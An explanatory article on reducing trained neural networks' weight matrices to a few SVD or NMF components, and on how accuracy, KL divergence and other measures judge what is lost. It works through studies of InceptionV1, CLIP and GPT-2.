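# Reducing the weight matrices of trained neural networks to a few components, and what is lost

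## What it means to reduce a weight matrix to components, and how the loss is measured

A neural network computes with weight matrices, which are tables of numbers that set how strongly each input of a layer affects each of its outputs. A training algorithm sets these numbers without recording what they are for, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the network produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this by studying the network's internal parts. The matrices are too large to read entry by entry, so researchers often rewrite one as a sum of simple parts, called components, and study only a few of them. How much is lost by dropping the rest depends on the measure used, and common measures can disagree badly.

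A layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and computes each output by multiplying every input by its own weight and adding the results. In matrix notation, the outputs together are Wx, where the entry in row i and column j of W is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. Increasing an input raises the output if the entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative. A zero means there is no connection. Many layers then add a constant to each output and pass the result through a fixed non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

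In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, which are hard to read but are what one ultimately has to understand. They also pointed out that AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, whose wiring diagrams of brains show only which connections exist, because in an artificial network the strength of every connection is available too. The difficulty is that there are so many weights. Looking only at the largest leaves out a long tail of small ones, and Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much those matter.

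Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a test case. One of its matrices connects 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs and so has 2,359,296 entries. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take about 27 days. The model has 24 matrices of this size, which contain a little under half of its 124 million parameters.

### Rank-one matrices and the singular value decomposition

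The usual building block is the outer product of two lists of numbers. If u has one number per output and v has one number per input, their outer product, written uvᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. For example, if u = (1, 3) and v = (1, 1), the rows are (1, 1) and (3, 3). Every row is a multiple of v, so the two lists determine the whole matrix.

Multiplying such a matrix by an input x gives u(v·x), where v·x is the sum of the products of matching entries and measures how far x points along v. The output is always u scaled by this number. Researchers say that the component reads the direction v and writes the direction u.

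The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so a single outer product has rank one. A matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has a rank of at most 768. Storing one rank-one component of that shape takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so storing ten takes 38,400, or 1.6% of the numbers in the original matrix. Storing more than 614 components takes more numbers than storing the matrix itself.

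A matrix has infinitely many splittings into rank-one parts. The singular value decomposition (SVD) picks out one with special properties:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and each v has length one, all the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are all the v's. The singular values σ are the strengths of the components, in descending order. One can build the decomposition greedily. The first direction, v₁, is the input direction of length one that W stretches the most, σ₁ is the stretch factor, and u₁ is the direction of the result. The next component comes from the same search among the directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on until no directions are left. If two singular values are equal, their directions are not unique, and any perpendicular set within the space they share will do.

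Truncation keeps a matrix's strongest components and deletes the rest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. With each component multiplied by its singular value, the stronger has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the weaker has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They add up exactly to the original. Keeping only the stronger component gives a matrix that is close to the original by one standard, since it retains 90% of the sum of the squared entries. However, individual connections change substantially. The original has no connection from the second input to the first output, but the truncated matrix has one of strength 1.5, and the connection of strength 3 shrinks to half.

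### What the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees

The mathematical guarantee for truncation comes from *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (Eckart and Young, 1936), which addressed a problem in psychological testing. When a group of people takes several tests, their scores form a table. The factor theory of the time assumed that a few underlying abilities explain the scores, or in matrix terms, that a matrix of low rank comes close to the table. Eckart and Young asked which matrix of a given rank comes closest.

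Their answer was the truncated SVD. Among all matrices of rank k, it has the smallest sum of squared entry-by-entry differences from W. That sum equals σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …, the squares of the singular values that truncation drops. The solution is unique unless σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are equal. The proof uses the fact that rotating the inputs or outputs of a matrix leaves its sum of squares unchanged. At the best approximation, no small rotation can reduce the distance, so the approximation must share its directions with W. The distance is then smallest when the approximation's k strengths equal the k largest singular values of W.

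Cook (2018) notes in *Optimal low-rank matrix approximation* that the truncated SVD also gives the smallest error in the 2-norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch an input of length one. This error is exactly σₖ₊₁, the first singular value left out.

Both statements are about W as a table of numbers. Eckart and Young gave every entry "equal weight", which is reasonable for test scores. In a network, some connections carry large signals on every input and others carry hardly anything, so errors in their weights don't matter equally. The theorem doesn't account for the inputs or the later layers, which may be unaffected by an error or amplify it. So truncation can be optimal by Eckart and Young's 1936 criterion and still ruin the network, and another matrix of the same rank, further from W by that criterion, may do less harm. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any component means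 anything, which Eckart and Young treated as a separate question.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Cancellation between SVD components can make them hard to interpret individually. In the small example above, the original matrix contains a zero, which the decomposition produces by adding 1.5 and −1.5, so a reader can't tell from either component alone that the connection is missing. Such cancellation is almost unavoidable because when all the numbers in v₁ are positive, any direction perpendicular to it must contain both positive and negative numbers.

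Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table V that has no negative entries by the product of two smaller tables, A and B, which also have none. Each column of A, multiplied by the matching row of B, makes one rank-one component. Since no component can subtract from another, each has to be a part of the whole in a fairly literal sense. Nguyen's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* describes the best-known demonstration, from 1999, in which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung factorised photographs of faces. NMF produced eyes, noses and mouths, whereas principal component analysis, which is the SVD applied to data, produced ghostly whole faces that make sense only in combination.

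No formula gives the best non-negative A and B. Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, described a procedure that starts from non-negative guesses for both and improves them in turn. To update B, it multiplies each entry by the corresponding entry of AᵀV divided by the corresponding entry of AᵀAB. This ratio is never negative, so the entries stay non-negative, and it equals one when AB already matches V. Lee and Seung proved that the squared error never rises from one step to the next. They gave a similar rule for another measure of error, a relative of the KL divergence described below. With one of the two tables fixed, any local optimum is also the best overall, but when both vary there can be many worse local optima, so a different starting guess can lead to different components.

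Even an exact NMF need not be unique. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) can be split exactly into either its two columns or its two rows, with no negative numbers in either case. When the number of components rises from two to three, the SVD keeps the first two and adds one, whereas NMF may produce three new ones. The weight matrices of trained networks contain negative entries, so researchers have to adapt NMF to use it on them, for instance by requiring only one of the two factor matrices to be non-negative.

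### The parts of a transformer

Several of the matrices that researchers decompose come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each part of the network takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line. A final matrix converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

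GPT-2 small has twelve successive blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each of these, and multiplies by another matrix to return to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, twelve in GPT-2 small. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as two largely independent computations. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends. It combines the vectors of two tokens into a score, and the head converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies.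 As Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, explains it, the head transforms the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones with the OV matrix, scales each by its attention weight, and adds the sum to the stream.

Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, with 589,824 entries each. But each is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix, so its rank cannot exceed 64. These attention matrices therefore have low rank by design, even before truncation. The MLP matrices have no such limit.

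### Superposition

A component of a matrix may not match a single feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or the language of a text. One reason is that a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called this superposition and deliberately produced it in very small networks. They had a network compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three, much as a truncated SVD would. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two of them in overlapping directions.

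Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle. A feature present at full strength then registers at 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and this false reading is the interference that superposition causes. The network can remove it by subtracting a small constant and applying a ReLU, as long as two features rarely occur together. An SVD of the matrix that writes the five features gives exactly two components, because the space has two dimensions, and does not reveal that there are five features. The two singular values are equal, so the directions of the components are arbitrary.

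Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones. But if large models do rely on superposition, perpendicular components cannot match their overlapping features one for one. Overlap between features also creates connections in the weights, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) regards as a central difficulty in explaining a whole model rather than its response to one example.

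### Four ways to measure the loss

The easiest measure to compute is the share of squared weight, which requires only the matrix. It is the sum of the squares of the singular values kept, divided by the sum of the squares of all the singular values. Papers call this share the "energy" or the "variance explained". By the Eckart–Young theorem, the remaining share is the relative squared error of the truncated matrix. The measure needs a baseline for comparison. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 independent random numbers, the ten strongest components hold about 3% of the squared weight. A trained matrix of the same size whose top ten hold 30% clearly has structure, but the other 70% is not necessarily noise.

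A more demanding approach compares the layer's outputs on real inputs. We collect the vectors that reach the layer while the network processes ordinary text or images, compute the output with the original matrix and with the truncated one, and average the squared difference. Each SVD component that truncation removes adds σ² times the mean square of the inputs along its direction v to this error. The share of squared weight uses only σ², which in effect assumes that inputs are equally large in every direction.

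The share of squared weight lost can differ widely from the share of output lost, as a two-by-two matrix shows. Let W have 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 10 and 1, so the stronger component holds 100/101, or 99%, of the squared weight. Suppose the inputs have a mean square of 0.01 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The first output then has a mean square of 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the second also has a mean square of 1. Truncating W to rank one keeps 99% of the squared weight but removes the second output, which is half of the total mean square. If the inputs had the same mean square on both coordinates, the output loss would be 1%, the same as the share of squared weight removed.

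This example is realistic, because the size of a weight depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a ReLU layer supplies the first coordinate of the input to W. If we multiply the weights and the constant that feed that coordinate by 10, and divide the corresponding column of W by 10, the network still computes the same function. But W now has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and its strongest component holds 50% of the squared weight instead of 99%. Since the share of squared weight can change while the function stays the same, it isn't a reliable measure of what the network has lost. Some methods of compressing language models therefore take the inputs into account when determining what to delete.

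Measuring the error in one layer's output does not show whether that error affects the network's behaviour. To test this, researchers put the truncated matrix into the network, run the full network, and record the behavioural loss. Three quantities are common. Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are right. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The KL divergence compares the truncated network with the original, without using the correct answers. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the original network's probability for an answer and q is the truncated network's.

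These measures can also give different results. If the original network gives the right answer to a two-choice question a probability of 0.9 and the truncated network gives it 0.6, accuracy is unchanged, but cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the KL divergence is 0.23 (using natural logarithms). The KL divergence also measures changes on questions the original network got wrong, so it is the better choice for explaining the network as it is, including its mistakes.

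Behavioural loss is averaged over a test set, so it can hide severe damage to a rarely used skill. If truncation removes a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and the cross-entropy on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 5, the overall average rises by only about 0.005, which is easy to overlook. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular ability survived has to test for it directly.

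Worst-case loss is the largest error that omitting components could cause on any permitted input. For a single matrix truncated by SVD, the error is at most σₖ₊₁ times the length of the input. In the diagonal example, this bound equals the input's length, and typical inputs point almost entirely along the deleted direction, so the average error is close to the worst. There is no such formula for a whole network. One can search for inputs on which the truncated network goes wrong, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist, since a better search might succeed. A proof can guarantee that the error stays within a bound, and researchers have managed this for a small transformer, but the bound may be far larger than any error that actually occurs.

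### Compression for storage and compression for a reader

Engineers also truncate weight matrices, mostly to save memory and computing time, and they judge the result by its behavioural loss. Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025), in *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, replaced each layer of an image classifier with two thinner layers taken from its truncated SVD. (They first flattened the four-dimensional weight array of each convolutional layer into a matrix.) The network, a ResNet-18 trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, kept up to 91% accuracy with 70% fewer parameters, compared with about 94% before compression. However, they had trained it with a penalty that favoured smooth weights, which are easier to approximate at low rank, so the result is only weak evidence of how well an ordinary network would keep its accuracy under the same compression.

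Such a network can be used without understanding its components, but a low loss is of limited help to someone who wants to interpret them. Ten components of a GPT-2 matrix still contain 38,400 numbers, and a researcher has to find out what each direction represents. The loss also doesn't determine which components to look at. The truncated matrix can be written as a product AB, with one column of A and one row of B per component. For any invertible matrix Q of matching size, AQ and Q⁻¹B have the same product, so they give the same truncated matrix and the same score on all four measures, but their components can differ. The SVD selects one of these versions by requiring perpendicular directions, a mathematical convenience that may have nothing to do with how the network works.

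To check whether the components of test scores reflect real abilities, Eckart and Young proposed giving the same tests to two groups of people, decomposing the two tables of scores separately, and seeing whether both yield the same directions for the tests. They considered it appropriate to read the components as real abilities only if some such condition held. The analogous check for a network would be whether the same components appear in another training run, or whether removing one changes the behaviour that its label predicts.

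When Voss and colleagues reduced the weights of an image classifier to a few factors, some factors were harder to understand than individual neurons, or mixed several unrelated things. They also found that factors do not line up with the network's non-linear functions, which act on one neuron at a time. If one component adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the sum is −1, and the ReLU turns it into 0. A reader who keeps only the component with the larger singular value may keep the one that adds 2 and wrongly conclude that the neuron is active.

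## Image-classifier weights reduced to two or three factors

Voss and colleagues developed their methods on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes input from a small window of the layer below and applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a map, called a channel, of where the neuron's pattern occurs. Each layer has many channels, one per neuron, so a neuron's weights form a block of numbers whose dimensions are width, height and input channels. The first layer's weights make sense when shown as small colour pictures, because its only input channels are the red, green and blue of the photograph. Later layers have far too many input channels to show this way.

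### One-sided NMF

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues reduced the input channels to three and displayed them as red, green and blue. They used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows negative numbers in one of its two factor matrices.

Suppose a neuron has a 5-by-5 window and 100 input channels, so 2,500 weights. We arrange them in a table with 25 rows, one per position, and 100 columns, one per channel. NMF with three components approximates this table by the product of a 25-by-3 table and a 3-by-100 table. Each row of the 3-by-100 table is a factor, a list of non-negative numbers showing how much each channel belongs to it. The 25-by-3 table shows how strongly each factor excites or inhibits the neuron at each position, so its entries can be positive or negative.

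To handle the negative weights, we can copy the positive weights into one table and the negative weights, with their signs reversed, into another. We then stack the two tables, factorise the stack, and subtract the second half of the resulting spatial table from the first half. Several neurons can share factors if we stack their tables too, because the columns stand for the same channels in every table.

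The picture of the neuron is then a grid of 25 coloured squares, in which the amounts of red, green and blue show the strengths of the three factors. It shows 75 of the 375 numbers in the factorisation and omits the 300 that define what the colours stand for. Voss and colleagues therefore recommended the picture as a quick check that a neuron has learned some spatial structure, and said that it shows little about what the weights do in the larger network.

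### High-low frequency detectors

Their main example of factors with a meaning is a family of neurons in an early layer called mixed3a. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that fifteen of this layer's 256 neurons respond to fine detail (high frequency) on one side of their window and a smooth area (low frequency) on the other. A hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background will activate one. When the researchers rotated artificial images of such transitions, each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the detectors covered all angles.

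The layer before it, conv2d2, has 192 neurons. Most of its strong connections to any one detector fall into two groups, one of which excites the detector where the other inhibits it. Across detectors, the two groups contain the same neurons and only the spatial arrangement changes. To check this, Schubert and colleagues applied one-sided NMF with two factors to the connections of six detectors together. If each detector has a 3-by-3 window, this factorization replaces 10,368 numbers with 492.

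Each factor is a weighted combination of conv2d2 neurons. The high-frequency factor includes neuron conv2d2 123, and the five neurons listed for it have coefficients of 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. The five listed for the low-frequency factor have 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. The coefficients fall slowly, and the fifth low-frequency neuron still has 77% of the weight of the first, so many more neurons probably have a similar weight. Neither article gives a total for them.

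To find out what the factors respond to, the researchers used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron or combination of neurons activates as strongly as possible. One factor produced a generic, finely textured image and the other a smooth one. They then measured each factor's response to artificial patterns of different frequencies, averaged over all rotations. The factor labelled high-frequency responded to high frequencies, and the one labelled low-frequency responded to low ones.

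Despite its label, the high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the detectors' feature visualisations. The neuron conv2d2 181 doesn't fit the labels neatly either, because it already detects contrasts in texture and so has a spatial structure of its own. Schubert and colleagues expected it to excite a matching detector in a stripe down the middle of the window, but it contributed like an ordinary member of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall.

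The number of factors depends partly on the method. Consider a detector with two positions and four input channels, two for fine texture and two for smooth areas, and weights of (2, 1, −2, −1) on the left and (−2, −1, 2, 1) on the right. One-sided NMF gives a texture factor (2, 1, 0, 0) and a smoothness factor (0, 0, 2, 1), with opposite signs at each position. But the right weights are −1 times the left weights, so the weight matrix has rank one, and an SVD reproduces it exactly with one component, "texture minus smoothness". In InceptionV1 the two spatial patterns are also close to mirror images of each other, so an SVD could probably capture most of both factors with one component. NMF uses more components here, but they are easier to name.

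The architecture may also have made the factors look cleaner than they would otherwise be. The signal from conv2d2 passes through a bottleneck, a layer that mixes the channels down to a smaller number before the detectors apply their spatial weights. Schubert and colleagues pointed out that this closely resembles the structure NMF imposes. However, they recovered similar pairs of factors from three other classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, including models without this bottleneck. Eckart and Young wanted this kind of check for test scores, and it is the best evidence that the two factors are more than a by-product of the factorisation.

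### What the researchers measured

Voss and colleagues wrote that a very small number of components can often "explain much of the variance" in the weights. They did not report how much for either of their examples, the high-low frequency detectors and the neurons that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The amount is also missing from the companion articles on the detectors and on weight banding.

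Even in a 25-by-100 table of independent random numbers, the three strongest SVD components hold more than a fifth of the squared weight. If three factors held 30%, that would therefore be weak evidence of structure, while 90% would be strong evidence. Readers of the articles can't tell which figure is closer to the actual share.

The researchers also did not put the factorised weights back into InceptionV1 and measure its accuracy. The tests with artificial patterns show what the factors respond to, but the detectors could still depend on connections that the factors omit. A simple way to check would have been to rebuild the six detectors from two factors, repeat the rotation test, and then run the whole classifier on ordinary photographs.

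The same group came closer to this with another family of neurons. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves and wrote the weights of an artificial version by hand. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This behavioural test was of an explanation the researchers had built up neuron by neuron, so it provides no evidence about how much NMF loses.

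### Weight banding

The three-colour picture led to one unexpected discovery. Schubert noticed that in the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, nearly every neuron's grid consisted of horizontal stripes, which he took for a bug. Inspecting single weights would not have revealed the pattern, because no individual weight is unusual.

In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) suspected that global average pooling causes the horizontal stripes. This step, near the end of many classifiers, averages each channel over the whole image and so discards all information about position. The stripes mean that a neuron's weights depend on vertical position and hardly at all on horizontal position, so the network may be recording whether something is high or low in the picture before pooling removes that information. AlexNet, an older classifier without global average pooling, has no stripes.

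To test the idea, they trained a simplified network on 1.2 million photographs and changed one thing at a time. When they rotated all the photographs by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern comes from the images rather than a numerical fault. The stripes disappeared when they removed the pooling. To their surprise, pooling only along the horizontal axis, which preserves vertical position, removed the stripes from the last layer but not from the one before.

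They then retrained three standard classifiers from scratch. Rotation had the expected effect in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the full explanation.

These experiments are stronger than anything the group did on the high-low frequency factors, because they involved changing the suspected cause and observing the effect. They also depend much less on the accuracy of the factorisation. A pattern this uniform would be visible even in a crude summary, and the experiments would be just as convincing if the three colours left out half of the squared weight.

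### Expanded weights and cancellation

Researchers often want to relate neurons that are two or more layers apart. For these, Voss and colleagues used "expanded weights", the product of the weight matrices in between. In practice, they removed the non-linear functions along the way, or replaced them with the closest linear ones, and then calculated how much a small change in the earlier neuron would change the later one.

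Expanded weights sometimes reveal a simple structure. For example, neuron mixed3b 208 combines several detectors that separate black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Its expanded weights, one layer further back, show that together these detect an absence of colour in the centre of the window. The connections between conv2d2 and the high-low frequency detectors are also expanded weights, because the bottleneck lies between them. Schubert and colleagues conceded that removing the non-linear functions is "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour, but thought it gave a reasonable idea of how one neuron could influence another.

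The approximation fails badly for boundary detectors. The neuron mixed3b 345 detects vertical boundaries between objects, and high-low frequency detectors excite it strongly whichever side the fine texture is on. Suppose one of these frequency detectors computes ReLU(l − r), where l and r are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, its mirror image computes ReLU(r − l), and the boundary detector adds the two. If l is 2 and r is 0, the two frequency detectors output 2 and 0, so the boundary detector responds with 2. Without the ReLUs, the sum would be (l − r) + (r − l), which is always zero. The expanded weights omit the ReLUs, so the weights from texture to boundary are zero even though fine texture on one side activates the neuron.

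Voss and colleagues found that the InceptionV1 neuron conv2d2 89 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, but this influence disappears in the expanded weights between conv2d2 89 and mixed3b 345. Because the connection is lost before factorisation begins, no factorisation can recover it, even one that keeps 100% of the squared expanded weight.

Voss and colleagues mentioned several possible remedies but left them for a future article. They included finding the largest influence one neuron can have on another under any conditions, and calculating the influence for particular images and sorting the results into typical cases. All of these remedies depend on the network's inputs, so a reader can't apply them using the weights alone.

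### Mixed factors and incompatible summaries

Boundary detectors can yield components that are hard to interpret, even without cancellation. One-sided NMF groups input channels that have similar weights at similar positions. The boundary detector mixed3b 345 has similar weights for both kinds of high-low frequency detector, so the basic method puts both into one component. The component accurately describes the weights, but its neurons respond to opposite patterns, so a researcher trying to label it will find no single property that they all detect.

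Summarising each neuron separately also increases the number of things to label. With three factors for each of the 480 neurons in layer mixed3b, a complete description would need 1,440 factors, all of them combinations of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. A factor from one neuron's summary doesn't necessarily match any factor from another's. Voss and colleagues saw no way to get a bigger picture of the model except by converting the components back into neurons. Shared factors avoid the problem, but only for families such as the high-low frequency detectors, in which many neurons use the same inputs.

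The factors also don't line up with the ReLUs, and the long tail of small weights remains uninterpreted. Because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, Voss and colleagues suspected that the tail could contain "a very important and subtle story". They had some hope for sparse networks, in which training eliminates most of the small weights, but considered it speculative whether findings from sparse networks would apply to ordinary ones. Evidence from language models is mixed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had an automated system describe when each weight matters and checked the descriptions on new text. One short description per weight worked for 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers, a higher fraction than in ordinary transformers, but most of the weights remained unexplained.

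### The SVD of convolutional weights

The SVD has been less common than NMF in this line of work, but Voss and colleagues (2021) used it in *Branch Specialization*. They took the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two layers, to ignore their signs, and decomposed the resulting matrix. The strongest component separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to sort neurons by frequency. From this they predicted that a network whose first layer was split into branches would divide its neurons among them by both colour and frequency. They then trained a network with four branches, and its neurons seemed to divide this way, with one branch for fine black-and-white detail and another for coarse colour.

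In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) extended the method to every layer. The components depend on how one flattens a layer's four-dimensional weight array into a matrix. They gave each neuron one row containing all its weights, so each component pairs an input pattern across the whole window and all input channels with a mixture of the layer's neurons. Voss and colleagues instead used positions as rows, so the same layer may have low rank in one arrangement and high rank in the other.

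Another option is to write the layer's effect on the entire image as one matrix, with a copy of the weights for every position. For the second convolutional layer of the classifier VGG-16, that matrix has about 3.2 million singular values, compared with 64 for the compact version. To choose between them, Praggastis and colleagues used an existing measure that predicts a network's accuracy from the distribution of its singular values. On three families of classifiers, the measure predicted accuracy considerably better when applied to the compact version.

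This suggests that the compact singular values reflect something about how well training went, but it doesn't show that the network can run on its strongest components alone. Praggastis and colleagues did not measure accuracy after deleting components, and they left pruning to future work. Later work by Runkel and colleagues shows that such a test is feasible.

Their method of interpretation assumes that the features most important to the network are those with the largest singular values. In a later online forum comment that casts doubt on this, co-author Davis Brown wrote that the top component was "systematically less interpretable" than the others. In VGG-16 it tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture common to many classes of image. Some other components were clearer than individual neurons. A component can be strong simply because many classes use it, so keeping only the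 strongest components may lose the ones that distinguish the classes.

### Singular components of an image transformer

More recent work on vision models does include behavioural tests. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the words for it. They took an SVD of the OV matrix of every attention head in the last four layers of CLIP's image transformer, which gives 64 components per head and 4,096 in total.

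The labeling algorithm compares the direction a component writes with the directions of words and phrases from a large dictionary. It selects the best match, subtracts its contribution, and then looks for another phrase that fits the remainder and is related in meaning to those already chosen. For one component in the last layer, it chose "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. Preferring related phrases makes the labels easier to read, but it may also make a component look more coherent than it is.

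For the first test, they replaced each component's direction in the last layer with the one rebuilt from its phrases. Accuracy on several image-classification tasks hardly fell, even though the rebuilt directions never matched all the originals perfectly. But they kept all 64 components of each head, so this tested the quality of the labels and not whether a few components would be enough.

The second test used photographs of birds on misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. Gentile and colleagues set the singular value of every component with a background-related label to zero. If the labels are right, the model should rely less on the background and classify the birds better.

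| Components or heads removed | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of components, chosen at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads with background-related labels | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Components with background-related labels | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The comparison with random removal is good evidence that the labels identify something real. But removing whole heads achieves most of the same improvement, and dividing the heads into components adds only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 in the worst group. Gains on other tasks were much smaller. Strengthening the components relevant to a task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures. Suppressing components related to nudity and violence raised the rate at which unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe image only from 29.3%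 to 29.5%.

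## Singular vectors of GPT-2's weights read as lists of words

Gentile and colleagues could label CLIP's components because the model places images and words in the same space. Language models allow a similar shortcut through their last matrix, the unembedding, which converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The network then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The unembedding can also convert any direction in the stream into logits, including the directions that a weight matrix's components read or write.

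### Eigenvalues as a score for copying

The coarsest summary of this kind reduces an attention head's OV matrix to one number. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* to find heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict it next. They multiplied the OV matrix by the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, on one side and by the unembedding on the other. The entry in row i and column j of the resulting table is how much attending to token j raises the logit of token i. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64.

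An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue here means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. In a transformer with a single attention layer, ten of the twelve heads appeared to be copying.

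Elhage and colleagues warned that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Suppose there are only two tokens and the table has rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1). The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect score. But attending to the second token raises the first token's logit by 3 and lowers the second token's own logit by 1. They still considered positive eigenvalues strong evidence that a head copies on average, though the score doesn't show which words it copies.

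### From a singular vector to a list of words

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI company Conjecture, kept more detail in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* (2022). They mostly studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks of 16 heads and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers. They took the SVD of an OV or MLP matrix and selected the singular vectors with as many entries as the stream. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding gives a logit for every token, and the tokens with the highest logits form a readable list. The list describes what a component reads from the stream if the matrix leads into an MLP layer, and what it writes to the stream if the matrix leads out.

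Head 10 in layer 22 is one of Millidge and Black's clearest examples. Its strongest component lists very common words. The second component's list is about writing, the third and fourth are about recordings and ways of making them, the fifth and sixth are about journals, newspapers and reading, and the seventh is about social media, especially Twitter. They found that heads often have a broad subject like this, which the components divide into narrower ones. But head 3 in the same layer has separate components for unrelated things such as frost, rain, killings and dogs, and many of head 2's lists are unreadable or contain only punctuation.

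Each component has two lists, the tokens with the highest logits and those with the lowest. The second list can be as informative as the first, because reversing the signs of both the component's singular vectors leaves the matrix unchanged. One component of head 3 has words for fire in one list and words for ice in the other.

A list of top tokens captures only part of a singular vector. When Millidge and Black converted a vector's top tokens back into a direction, its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The rebuilt direction therefore accounts for about a quarter of the original vector's squared length. Millidge and Black didn't know why so much was missing and thought a better conversion might recover more.

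### How many lists are readable

Millidge and Black claimed that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks are highly interpretable. To measure this more carefully, they read the lists for 40 components of the MLP input matrix in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 blocks. Reading the 960 lists took about six hours, a little over 20 seconds each. They accepted a list if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and rejected it if it clearly mixed several themes. The share they accepted rose almost steadily with depth. The share was low for the strongest component in each block, highest for those in the middle of the 40, and lower again for the weakest.

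Labelling 50 components by hand for each of the model's attention heads would have taken about 100 hours, so the researchers also tried using GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. They prompted it to name the theme of a list or answer that there was none, then used a second prompt to have it check the proposed theme. They counted a component as interpretable only if GPT-3 named a theme and then confirmed it. In three sizes of GPT-2, the share of interpretable components among the 30 strongest in each MLP matrix rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones.

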